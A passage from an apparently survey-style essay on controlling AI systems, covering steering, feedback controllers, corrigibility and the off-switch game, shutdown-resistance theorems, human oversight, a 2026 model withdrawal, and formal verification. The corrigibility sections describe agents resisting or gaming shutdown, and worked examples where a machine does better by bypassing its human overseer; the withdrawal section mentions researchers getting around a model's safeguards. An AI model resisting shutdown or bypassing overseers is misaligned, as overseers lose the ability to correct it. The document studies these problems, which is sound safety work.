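Some side effects of steering weaken safety training. *SteeringSafety* (2025) reports that steering a model's tendency to refuse requests widely affects its other behaviour. The effects on explicit bias and everyday moral judgement ranged from severe in Llama-3.1-8B to negligible in Qwen-2.5-7B, so a steering direction needs to be tested again on each model. Some of the damage may be avoidable. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) describes a way to find and remove the part of a steering direction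 that harms safety while keeping most of the intended effect.

### Feedback while the model runs

Ordinary steering applies the same adjustment to a model whether or not it is needed. Amo Alonso and Pavone propose using feedback, so that a controller measures some property while the model runs and corrects it only when it leaves an allowed range. They describe a language model as a set of nested processes, which run across the tokens, through the layers, from one generated token to the next, and from one interaction with the world to the next. Each process could have its own controller.

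Their most concrete example acts between layers. The sensor is a linear probe with the reading s = w·h + b. If the reading is above the upper limit s_max, the controller adds

u = (s_max − s)w/‖w‖²

to the activations, which is the smallest change that brings the reading back to the limit. A similar rule applies below the lower limit, and within the range the controller does nothing. Take a probe with weights (2, −1), b = 0 and an upper limit of 3. The activations (3, 1) give a reading of 5, so the controller adds (−0.8, 0.4). The result is (2.2, 1.4), which reads exactly 3.

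A correction that switches itself off should disturb a model less than one that is always applied, and two results are encouraging. Amo Alonso and Pavone report that a controller of this kind made Llama-3-8B's text less negative while keeping it about as natural as before. In a simulator, another slowed down a robot without reducing its success rate.

The proposal rests on a general claim about engineering, that a system's behaviour "can be governed without being fully understood". Amo Alonso and Pavone argue that engineers controlled jet engines and chemical reactors by measuring a few important quantities and correcting them continuously, without ever working out every detail. The claim is plainly true of many machines, and prompting shows that it is partly true of language models. Whether it extends to the behaviour that matters most for safety depends on the sensor and the correction.

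Unlike an engine's thermometer, a probe may measure something other than the property it is labelled with. If a probe for hostility mostly detects swear words, a controller that uses it will remove the swearing but leave polite threats. The controller will still keep the probe's reading in the allowed range, so the operator cannot use that reading to judge whether the control works. The operator needs a second measurement that the controller does not act on.

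The correction must also have a predictable effect. An engineer whose thermostat overshoots can turn down the strength of its response. The models that overshot in GenCtrl received exact numerical feedback, but nobody knows in advance how far the words "too formal" will move a given model. The strength of a correction is easier to adjust when it is a direction added to the activations, but the side effects that Ong and colleagues measured mean a controller for one property will often disturb others. Controllers may also disturb one another. Amo Alonso and Pavone acknowledge that researchers have so far designed and tested each controller separately, and that coordinating them remains an open problem.

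They are too optimistic about guarantees. They suggest that regulators could use certificates like those from GenCtrl, and write that such a certificate "holds independent of any particular prompt distribution". But in the GenCtrl paper, Cheng and colleagues, who include Amo Alonso, say that their guarantees hold only for the inputs, openings and measuring function that the tester chose. The narrower claim is the correct one, because the proof relies on samples drawn from those distributions. A regulator who accepted the broader claim would be certifying behaviour in conditions that nobody had sampled.

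Feedback control is most promising for properties that people can measure directly and that respond steadily to correction, such as sentiment or the speed of a robot arm. Nobody has a comparable way to measure whether an agent is doing what its user would want. Developing one would require much of the understanding that feedback control was meant to make unnecessary.

Feedback also corrects an error only after measuring it, which is too late for irreversible actions. Amo Alonso and Pavone themselves regard control over a model's exchanges with the world as a last line of defence, because a correction at that point comes after the model has produced its action.

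## Can an AI system be built so that people can stop and correct it?

Feedback control adjusts a system while it runs, but sometimes people need to stop it. The system can carry out an instruction to stop. The operator can cut it off, for example by ending the program that runs an agent or cancelling the agent's passwords. The provider, the company that runs the model on its own computers, can withdraw the model from all customers.

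If people rely on an AI system to stop when told, a fault in its behaviour may also affect how it responds to the stop command. Cutting the system off works whatever it would have done next, but someone has to notice the problem in time and have a control that the system cannot alter. Withdrawing the model stops every customer from using it at once, provided that nobody else has a copy of the weights.

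### Removing the reason to resist

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues call an AI system corrigible if it "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention". Such a system tolerates or assists attempts to change it or switch it off, and does not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It repairs broken safety measures, or at least reports that they are broken. It keeps these properties when it modifies itself, and passes them on to any systems it builds.

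The paper studies agents that always choose the action with the highest expected utility, where utility measures how well an outcome meets the agent's goal. For almost any goal, the agent achieves less if it is shut down, so it has an incentive to prevent shutdown even if nobody gave it a drive for self-preservation. Penalties for deception or for blocking the off button don't remove this incentive, and the agent gains by finding methods that the penalties don't cover. Soares and colleagues compare adding such penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element.

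Programmers could instead reward the agent for shutting down, but the size of the reward is critical. Suppose an agent's normal work is worth 10, and there is a 50% chance that someone will press its shutdown button. With some effort, which lowers the value of its work to 9, the agent can change that chance to 10% or 90%. Its expected utility is then:

| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Make a press unlikely (10%) | Make a press likely (90%) |
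|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

An agent that is rewarded when its stop button is pressed leaves the button alone only if the reward is close to the value of its normal work. If the reward is too high, the agent may deliberately cause harm to get someone to press the button. The right reward also changes with the agent's prospects, so a reward that was right at the start soon becomes wrong.

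Soares and colleagues therefore examine utility indifference, a technique from Stuart Armstrong that keeps adjusting the reward. It adds to the shutdown utility a correction for each action a,

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a],

where U_N is the utility of normal work, U_S is the utility of shutting down, and E means the expected value. The agent now expects the same total whether or not anyone presses the button, so it will not give up any of its normal work to change the odds.

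However, the correction also makes up for losses that ought to matter to the agent. If the agent writes software for construction machinery, it will not accept even a slight inconvenience to make the machinery obey the shutdown button. The agent can also gain by pressing its own button after bad luck. Suppose it receives 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5 on average. If the agent first builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, which is worth 10. The correction raises the tails case to 10 as well, so the agent builds the arm.

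Soares and colleagues concluded that no known proposal met all their conditions. Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, later designed a safety layer to counteract such agents' incentive to resist changes. Corrigibility remains an attractive goal because it does not require full agreement on values. Nayebi (2026) describes it as a more neutral target than specifying everything people care about.

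### The off-switch game

Another approach makes the machine uncertain about its goal. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a game in which a machine tries to do what is best for a person but doesn't know her preferences exactly. The machine can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the machine off.

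Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting without asking has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, and switching off is worth 0. If the machine waits and she judges correctly, she allows the good action and stops the bad one, which gives an expected value of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. Leaving the switch working is the machine's best option because her decision contains information that it lacks. Lightning that was equally likely to trip the switch whether the action was good or bad would provide no such benefit.

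People make mistakes, though. If she decides wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth

0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.2 × e × 20 = 8 − 12e.

With an error rate of 10%, this is 6.8. At one third it is 4, the same as acting without asking, and above that the machine does better to bypass her. Bypassing the person is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car should not give the toddler an off switch.

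The incentive to wait shrinks as the machine becomes more confident. With the same payoffs, the figures are:

| Machine's probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a perfect judge | Error rate above which waiting does not pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0% |

A machine that is certain learns nothing from the person's decision, so any chance that she will wrongly stop it counts only as a loss. This is also true when the machine is certain but wrong, which is when she most needs the switch. Designers can't solve this by making the machine as uncertain as possible, because it then couldn't tell which actions are worth proposing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty makes the machine less useful, and that its usefulness falls more steeply when it has more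 options.

Soares and colleagues had already raised the deeper objection that a machine may be uncertain about what people want but follow a faulty rule for finding out. In their example, programmers tell a machine to maximise people's internal satisfaction and expect to correct it by expressing displeasure. The machine investigates whether opiates or stimulants give more satisfaction, and resists attempts to stop it from drugging people, because it is uncertain about the drugs' effects but not about the rule itself.

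The original game also assumes that the person knows everything the machine knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In one of their examples, a person wants to delete some files, and only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. Only the machine knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

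| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the machine always asks, her best policy is to refuse on version 1.0, where the average payoff is −1, and agree on version 2.0, where it is +2, for an overall average of 1. If the machine runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The best joint plan therefore bypasses her half the time, even though she makes no mistakes and both have the same goal.

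If the machine could tell her which code it had, she could decide correctly every time, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that a machine able to communicate everything it has observed can always defer to a rational person without loss. But giving the person more information, or allowing limited communication, can make the machine defer less often, so a designer cannot assume that every small gain in transparency will strengthen the incentive to defer.

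Garber and colleagues, citing earlier work by Freedman and Gleave, note that asking must also carry no penalty. In the first example, waiting for a perfect judge is no longer worthwhile if the delay reduces the value of the outcome by more than 4.

### Preferences that ignore shutdown

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved a more general version of the problem. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out the theorem and criticises how people use it. Under six assumptions about rational choice, an agent will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen without a press, and will try to cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen with one.

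Thornley's remedy is to remove the preference. His agents may prefer one outcome to another only if both take the same length of time. Such an agent can prefer a productive hour to a wasted hour, but has no preference between an hour and a day. Cullen and colleagues trained agents towards this in small simulated grids, where an agent collects coins and can press a button that makes the game longer. They measured neutrality as

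−Σ Pr(l) log₂ Pr(l),

where Pr(l) is the probability that the game has length l. With two possible lengths, the score is 1 if both are equally likely and 0 if the agent always brings about the same one. The agents learned to be nearly neutral while collecting almost as many coins as possible for each length.

Thorstad objects that neutrality can make an agent perform much worse. If a short game offers one coin and a long game offers 100, a neutral agent chooses each half the time and collects 50.5 on average, whereas an ordinary agent collects 100. A neutral cleaning robot might likewise have no reason to recharge its battery. The losses arise only where the agent can influence how long it runs, so they may be small if the operator controls that instead.

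Thorstad also doubts that the theorem gives much reason to expect a catastrophe. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. He argues that a request to stop is evidence that something is wrong, and that an agent that cares about human preferences will take it into account. This is a fair criticism of arguments that go straight from the theorem to disaster. It is less reassuring for a designer, because the stop command has to work even if training failed to make the agent care about human preferences.

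Krakovna and Kramár give another reason for concern. An agent encounters only some situations in training, and many reward functions fit them equally well. If one of these functions favours shutdown in a new situation, swapping the value of being off with that of a state the agent can keep returning to produces another function that fits the training. This new function favours staying on if the agent gives enough weight to the future. If there are many such states, and training is equally likely to produce each function, the agent will probably avoid shutdown. Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood because modern models generalise. For example, a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino one.

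In experiments that Thorstad reviews, some leading models kept working after a shutdown notice, but clearer instructions greatly reduced or eliminated this.

Other proposals have their own drawbacks. Goldstein and Robinson suggest making shutdown the agent's final goal, so that it would switch itself off if it escaped its constraints. Such an agent might cause harm to provoke a shutdown, as it might if the reward for shutdown were too high. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the shutdown command as part of a person's message to a machine about what they want. Non-Archimedean utilities are scales on which no amount of one good can make up for the loss of another. Soares and colleagues warned earlier that an agent that must preserve its off switch above all else could spend enormous resources repeatedly checking that the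 switch still works. Their warning would apply if obedience to shutdown had non-Archimedean priority.

Most of these results concern agents with an explicit utility or reward function. Language models have no such function written into them, and Thorstad notes that philosophers dispute whether it is right to describe AI agents as maximising goals. The theorems identify incentives that designers should avoid creating, but a company can't use them to determine whether its current model will stop when told to. It needs tests for that, and it also needs a way to stop the model that works even if the model does not comply.

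### Handing control to a person

An operator who cuts off an agent often has to take over its work. In their controllability specification, ISO/IEC call this a transfer of control, in which one controller replaces another. The new controller engages by taking over a set of control points, perhaps with a confirmation, and the old one disengages by releasing them. The transfer itself changes only who can give the next instruction, not what the system does.

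Suppose an agent is converting a company's customer database to a new format while a monitoring program supervises it, and an engineer has to step in. She needs the control points that suit her purpose, which ISO/IEC call the span of control. Here they might be the stop command and permission to write to the database. If the monitoring program releases these before she confirms that she has them, nobody is in control for a while.

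ISO/IEC count the time, energy and other resources used, and any effects on the surroundings, as the cost of control. Ideally, a transfer of control stays within reasonable limits of time and complexity and interrupts the work as little as possible. During the transfer, the engineer may not know how far it has progressed, and the system may still be carrying out an instruction from the previous controller. ISO/IEC want designers to plan the transfer to remove or reduce such uncertainty, and to test the transfer.

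Stopping a system can leave it in an unsafe state. ISO/IEC define a safe state as one that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. If an engineer stops an agent halfway through converting a company's records to a new format, the company may be unable to serve its customers. Programmers can avoid this by dividing the work into atomic operations, which the system either completes or does not perform at all. The engineer can then stop the agent between operations without leaving a record half changed.

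Physical work is harder to divide up. Soares and colleagues ask what an agent should do if it receives a shutdown command while constructing a building. Halting all the heavy machinery at once could endanger people nearby, but dismantling everything the agent has built would require parts of it to keep running for hours or days. ISO/IEC suggest that a system that fails to reach its target state can return to its original state and perhaps try again, but this doesn't help if the original state is what alarmed the operator.

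### When is human control meaningful?

A person can have every control point she needs and still have little influence over what happens. In debates about autonomous weapons, people discuss this problem as "meaningful human control". *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces the term to a 2013 report on British weapons systems by Article 36, a non-governmental organisation. By 2014, meaningful human control was a central theme of United Nations talks on autonomous weapons.

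The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven based their account of meaningful human control on a theory of moral responsibility with two conditions. The process that leads to an action must respond to reasons for and against acting, and the person responsible must own that process, in the sense of being answerable for it. An officer who approves every target that a program proposes, because he has no time to examine any of them, has the final say. But the decisions do not respond to his reasons, so his control is not meaningful.

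Liu and Xu acknowledge that the term has no agreed definition and that the United States has criticised it as subjective and vague. They describe it as more a philosophy of control than a theory engineers can apply. They advise matching the person's role to the risk. An AI system might handle data entry alone, moderate content under supervision, and only assist with decisions about surgery or weapons. They also want human decisions to take effect, for example when a doctor corrects a program's diagnosis.

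This advice gives people authority where the risk is highest, but they must also be able to use it. The outcome of the off-switch game depends on how often the person errs, and experiments in medicine suggest that people err most when the machine does. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists classified breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced group classified about 82% of scans correctly when the suggestion was correct and about 45% when it was wrong. For the least experienced group, the figures were about 80% and 20%.

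An average error rate can make a supervisor look more useful than she is. As a rough illustration, suppose supervisors had the same success rates when deciding whether to approve an action that is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Waiting for the experienced group would be worth 0.8 × 0.82 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.55 × 20, or about 4.4, slightly more than the 4 from acting without asking. Waiting for the inexperienced group would be worth only 3.2, even though their overall error rate of 32% would be just under the one-third limit, because too many of their errors would be approvals of harmful actions.

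Supervisors also need time to step in. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked drivers in a simulator to take back control from an automated car when nothing urgent was happening. The drivers took about 2 to 26 seconds. An AI agent can carry out many commands in 26 seconds, so a supervisor may do better to have the agent pause before risky actions than to rely on interrupting it.

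Radiologists and drivers do different work from people who oversee AI agents, so the exact figures probably don't carry over. But a company can measure how often its own supervisors catch bad proposals by mixing known bad ones in with the real ones, much as airports test their screeners with images of weapons. The results would also show how performance changes as supervisors have more decisions to review. Laws that require human oversight would be stronger if they required such measurements.

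### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two leading models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026 and withdrew both within days. They shared an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order that barred all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced the same day that the company would disable both models for every customer. Its other models stayed available. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. In ISO/IEC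 terms, it had no control point that would let it cut off foreign users without also cutting off American ones.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic called this a narrow bypass that did not justify recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people. It later reported that many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed the order on how Anthropic had reacted to concerns about the release.

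On 26 June, the government approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless coding requests. The company promised to give the government earlier access to new models and to report serious bypasses promptly. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result a fragile truce.

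This is good evidence that a provider can stop a hosted model quickly and completely, but weaker evidence that anyone can decide well when to do so. Most of the public technical evidence comes from Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in getting the models back, and the order gave no details of the security concern. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the government prevented harm or made the kind of error that counts against the person at the switch in the off-switch game. An error would at least have been reversible, since the company kept the weights and could restore the service.

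Much of the disruption fell on customers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig points out that companies had built access to such models into internal tools and autonomous agents. A withdrawal can stop those agents partway through their work, so customers need a safe state for the agents to fall back to or another model to switch to. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* quotes a software manager who said that security leaders were now wary of AI services that could disappear from the global market.

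### Models that nobody can recall

Some customers respond to this risk by running models on their own computers, which requires weights that the developer has made public. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120B, for example. If someone discovered a dangerous fault in that model, OpenAI could remove its own copy and publish a warning or a corrected version, but it could not delete the copies that other people had downloaded. A government could order companies to stop hosting the model, but it would still have to find everyone who ran it privately.

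The other ways of stopping a system remain, but they depend on whoever runs it. An operator can shut down her own copy as easily as any other program, and perhaps more easily than a service in another company's data centre. She can also retrain the model. Small changes to the weights can undo earlier training, so a developer can't rely on its model to still obey a stop command after others have modified it. Using public weights might give a careful hospital more control, because nobody can withdraw its model in the middle of a working day, but it gives a criminal gang the same protection from interference.

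Much the same applies to a private model if someone steals its weights. A developer can withhold a model's weights only until it publishes them, so it has to decide whether to publish using only its own tests and those of invited outsiders.

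## What can be mathematically proved about an AI system?

A test covers only the inputs that somebody tried. A proof can cover every input in a stated range, and what it establishes about a set of weights is true of every copy, including stolen ones, until someone changes the weights. Formal verification means proving in this way that a program or a neural network meets a specification. If f is the network, X is the set of inputs that matter, and ψ is the property the outputs should have, the claim to prove is

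for every x in X, ψ(f(x)) holds.

A verifier is a program that checks such claims by searching for a counterexample, an input in X whose output lacks the property. It may find one, prove that none exists, or stop without an answer.

### Bounds on a very small network

Take a network with one input, x, which can be any number from 0 to 1, and two units whose outputs it adds together:

y = max(2x − 1, 0) + max(1 − x, 0).

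Suppose y sets the speed of a motor that breaks at speeds above 1.2. An engineer could try a thousand values of x and never see a speed above 1, but she would have left infinitely many other values untested.

The simplest verifiers pass ranges through the network instead of single numbers. As x goes from 0 to 1, 2x − 1 goes from −1 to 1, so the first unit's output lies between 0 and 1. The second unit's output also lies between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2.

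This upper bound is sound, meaning y never exceeds it, but loose, because the true maximum is 1. The first unit reaches 1 only when x is 1, and the second only when x is 0, but the method adds the two maxima as if both could occur at once. Since 2 is more than 1.2, the verifier hasn't proved the motor safe, but it hasn't found a dangerous input either, so it must return "unknown".

Splitting the range improves the bound. For x between 0 and 0.5, the first unit outputs 0 and the second at most 1, so y is at most 1. For x between 0.5 and 1, the first unit outputs at most 1 and the second at most 0.5, so y is at most 1.5. The bound for the whole range is the larger, 1.5. Another split at 0.75 lowers it to 1.25, and one at 0.875 lowers it to 1.125, which proves the motor safe using four pieces. Further splits near x = 1 lower the bound to 1.0625, 1.03125 and so on, but never to exactly 1.

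Four pieces take little computation to check, but the number of pieces grows quickly with the number of inputs. Halving the range of every input once gives 32 pieces for a network with five inputs. For a small colour image, which has 3,072 input values, it would give a 925-digit number of pieces.

Better methods keep track of how each unit depends on x. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, describe one called CROWN, which replaces the bend in each unit with straight lines. If a unit computes max(z, 0) and z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

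max(z, 0) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

For the first unit of the motor network, z = 2x − 1, l = −1 and u = 1, so the right-hand side is x. The second unit equals 1 − x on this range, so y is at most x + (1 − x) = 1. This is the true maximum, and no split was needed to find it.

It works this well because only one unit bends. In a deep network, each straight line adds some slack, which builds up from layer to layer. When the bound is too loose, the verifier can use a method called branch and bound, which picks a unit and treats its on and off states as separate cases, because the unit has no bend within either state. With n undecided units, there can be 2ⁿ cases. A good verifier can rule out most of them in large groups, but this is not guaranteed.

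### Why some networks defeat every verifier

In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues introduced a verifier that could handle networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could. They also proved that verifying networks made of ReLU units is NP-complete. No known method solves any NP-complete problem quickly in every case, and a method that did so for one would give a fast method for all of them.

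The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. A 3-SAT puzzle has variables that are each 0 (false) or 1 (true), and a list of conditions such as "a or b or not c". A network can compute this condition as 1 − max(c − a − b, 0), which is 0 when a and b are 0 and c is 1, and 1 for every other combination. A second kind of output, a − max(2a − 1, 0), is zero only when a is 0 or 1, so keeping it at zero rules out values in between. The network can satisfy every condition with all the second outputs at zero exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, which most computer scientists think is impossible.

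The result concerns the worst case, and the networks that engineers want to verify may be much easier. But a verifier must either be complete, meaning that it always reaches an answer given enough time, or limit its running time and sometimes return "unknown". *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that verifiers for large networks usually limit their running time.

### What verifiers can handle

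Research groups compare their verifiers in an annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the best of 13 tools settled 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main part, 1,982 of them with a proof and 1,182 with a counterexample. The networks varied widely:

| Network | Parameters | What the verifier had to settle |
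|---|---|---|
| Controller for a simplified drone | 275 | Is the flight stable? |
| Aircraft collision warnings | 13,000 | Does the advice obey ten rules? |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Can a tiny change to an image change its label? |
| Image classifiers with 100 categories | 2.5–3.8 million | The same |
| VGG-16, an older image classifier | 138 million | Can a small change to one or more pixels change the label? |

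The aircraft networks are the ones Katz and colleagues studied. Some of the checks on them originally took days or never finished, and the 2026 competition allowed about two minutes for each. But the overall success rate is weak evidence about networks in general, because researchers choose cases that are neither trivial nor impossibly hard.

The vision transformers are the most relevant networks to compare with language models, since they have the same basic architecture. Their designers deliberately made them shallow and narrow, with two or three layers, and they label only about 60% of images correctly. The largest network in the competition is more than a thousand times smaller than a large language model, and the claims about it concern small changes to particular photographs.

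Memory is one obstacle to verifying larger networks. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculate that the weights of a single layer with 262,144 units and 4,096 inputs take up about 4 gigabytes, before the verifier stores its own calculations. Splitting the weights across two chips reduced peak memory by 34–39% on wide networks and left the bounds unchanged. Also splitting the calculations roughly halved peak memory, but made the bounds on deeper networks far looser.

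Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. One network in the competition sorts small photographs into ten categories and gets 83.5% right, while ordinary networks get well over 90% of these photographs right. For 66.0% of the photographs, a verifier proved that the network gives the right label and keeps it when every colour value changes by up to 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. Another network, trained to withstand changes of up to 8, gets 57.2% right, with proofs for 35.5%.

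Verifiers themselves have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong or as lacking a valid counterexample. To catch such errors, the organisers included cases with known answers, such as logic puzzles encoded as networks. Many proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so a network with a proven maximum output of 1 might output 1.0000001.

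Two researchers at Stony Brook University built the second-placed tool, Vibecheck, in two months using Claude Code, an AI system that did most of the work. Vibecheck settled 3,108 cases, and none of its answers appeared on the organisers' list of errors. This is good evidence, but not a guarantee, that its next answer will be right. Ladner and colleagues' long-term goal is for verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check, so that nobody needs to trust the verifier or whoever wrote it.

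### Proofs about language models

A language model with a limited context has a finite number of possible inputs, but far too many to check one at a time. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which allows about 4 × 10³⁷ texts of eight tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only query a model may have to try every input in the worst case. Proving a claim about every input in a set is therefore practical only if the set has a compact description, such as all texts that fit a certain pattern.

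Another option is to verify the model near one input. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies this to GPT-2, testing whether the predicted next token stays the same when the numbers that represent the text change slightly. The method needed a safety margin, which its designers set by checking its claims against random samples and deliberate attacks. With a large enough margin, they found no false claims in 150 tests on GPT-2, but the share of cases that passed fell from 54% to 40% at one setting. Choosing a margin because it worked in tests doesn't prove that the method's claims are true. The changes it covers are also tiny, and replacing even one word would probably be a larger change.

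*BEAVER* (2025) gives exact guarantees of a different kind for much larger models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters. It computes bounds on the probability that a model's answer breaks a rule, for instance by revealing private data. The method follows the model's possible answers token by token and adds up their probabilities. If the answers explored so far include compliant ones with a total probability of 70% and violating ones with a total of 10%, the probability of a violation is between 10% and 30%. Exploring more answers narrows the range, and the bounds hold whenever the operator stops. The method doesn't require understanding the model's internals, but a guarantee for one prompt doesn't extend to a differently worded one.

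Some developers might verify a small component but not the language model. One set of cases in the competition concerns filters that recognise when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human. A language model turns each question into 30 numbers, and a network with about 4,000 parameters classifies them. The researchers generated many rewordings of each question and drew the smallest box around the resulting numbers. A verifier then tries to prove that the filter gives the right answer everywhere in the box. The box contains infinitely many points, but a new rewording may fall outside it.

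### Guaranteed safe AI

Most of these proofs concern only a network's outputs, but whether an output is safe usually depends on what happens next in the world. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose that AI systems come with a quantitative guarantee built from three parts. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification states which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model. The verifier may instead prove an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

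Consider a controller for a water tank that overflows at 10 metres. In the world model, incoming water raises the level by at most 3 metres an hour, the drain valve takes half an hour to open, and the open valve lowers the level by 4 metres an hour. The specification is that the tank never overflows. If the controller opens the valve whenever the level reaches 8 metres, the water rises to at most 8 + 3 × 0.5 = 9.5 metres and then falls. This proves that the controller meets the specification, and the proof would be equally valid if the controller were a neural network that always opens the valve in time.

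A storm that raises the level by 5 metres an hour would still flood the tank, with the level at 10.5 metres by the time the valve opened. The proof would still be correct, because its world model excludes such storms. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model needn't be complete and can err on the side of overestimating dangers. But if this model included the storm, water would come in faster than the valve could drain it, and no controller could be proved to meet the specification. The specification may also leave out something important, such as the effect of the drained water on people downstream.

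The drone controller in the verification competition is a small-scale version of the scheme. The world model is a small neural network that approximates the drone's physics, and the verifier must prove that the controller keeps the drone stable. The guarantee applies to a real drone only as far as the approximation is accurate.

Critics doubt that the approach can extend much further. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs are about symbols and models, and that the AI threats people worry about most involve systems too complex to model accurately enough. A world model for a general-purpose assistant would have to predict what millions of people do with the assistant's answers. No one has such a model, and using more cautious assumptions doesn't help much, because almost any useful answer could contribute to harm if the assumptions are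 pessimistic enough. The objection is much weaker for water tanks, power electronics and software, whose behaviour engineers already model.

ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, has a programme, first led by Dalrymple, that originally aimed for guaranteed safety. ARIA planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would check other AI agents and provide guarantees like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation. In May 2026 the programme's new director, Nora Ammann, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that AI had advanced faster than expected and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA moved £18 million intended for training AI models into tools for mathematical modelling and proof. The programme, which ends in late 2027, now concentrates on making society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity.

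These reasons concern timing and politics, so they don't refute the original idea. But a programme created to constrain powerful AI with mathematical guarantees now mainly uses AI to produce guarantees for other things. Some proposals remain more ambitious. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that would learn world models that verifiers can analyse. This could save experts from writing the models, but someone would still have to establish how far they depart from reality.

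### When AI writes the proofs

ARIA's new plan relies on a rapid fall in the labour that proofs require. For years, engineers have used programs called proof assistants to prove that compilers, cryptographic libraries and operating systems are correct. A person writes the proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. Ammann describes how seL4, a verified operating system core, withstood sustained attacks by security experts on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. But the work of writing proofs grew so quickly with program size that few developers attempted it.

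Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reports that Claude Code could complete many difficult steps but needed an expert to manage the proof as a whole. By 2026, AI systems needed much less supervision. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* reports that dozens of agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. Mathematicians had expected this to take years. The proof has 13 million lines of Lean, a proof language, and uses 29,500 intermediate theorems. According to a technical note from Anthropic, people wrote only one line of Lean, the statement of the theorem, and otherwise gave only occasional advice about priorities.

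In October, the company Axiom Math did the same for the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of symmetry. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how its staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days to produce about 43.1 million lines of Lean. The original proof, by about 100 mathematicians, fills roughly 15,000 pages. The project found 34 noteworthy places where the published record needed repair. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues explain in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that one published argument had a problem and that their proof takes another route.

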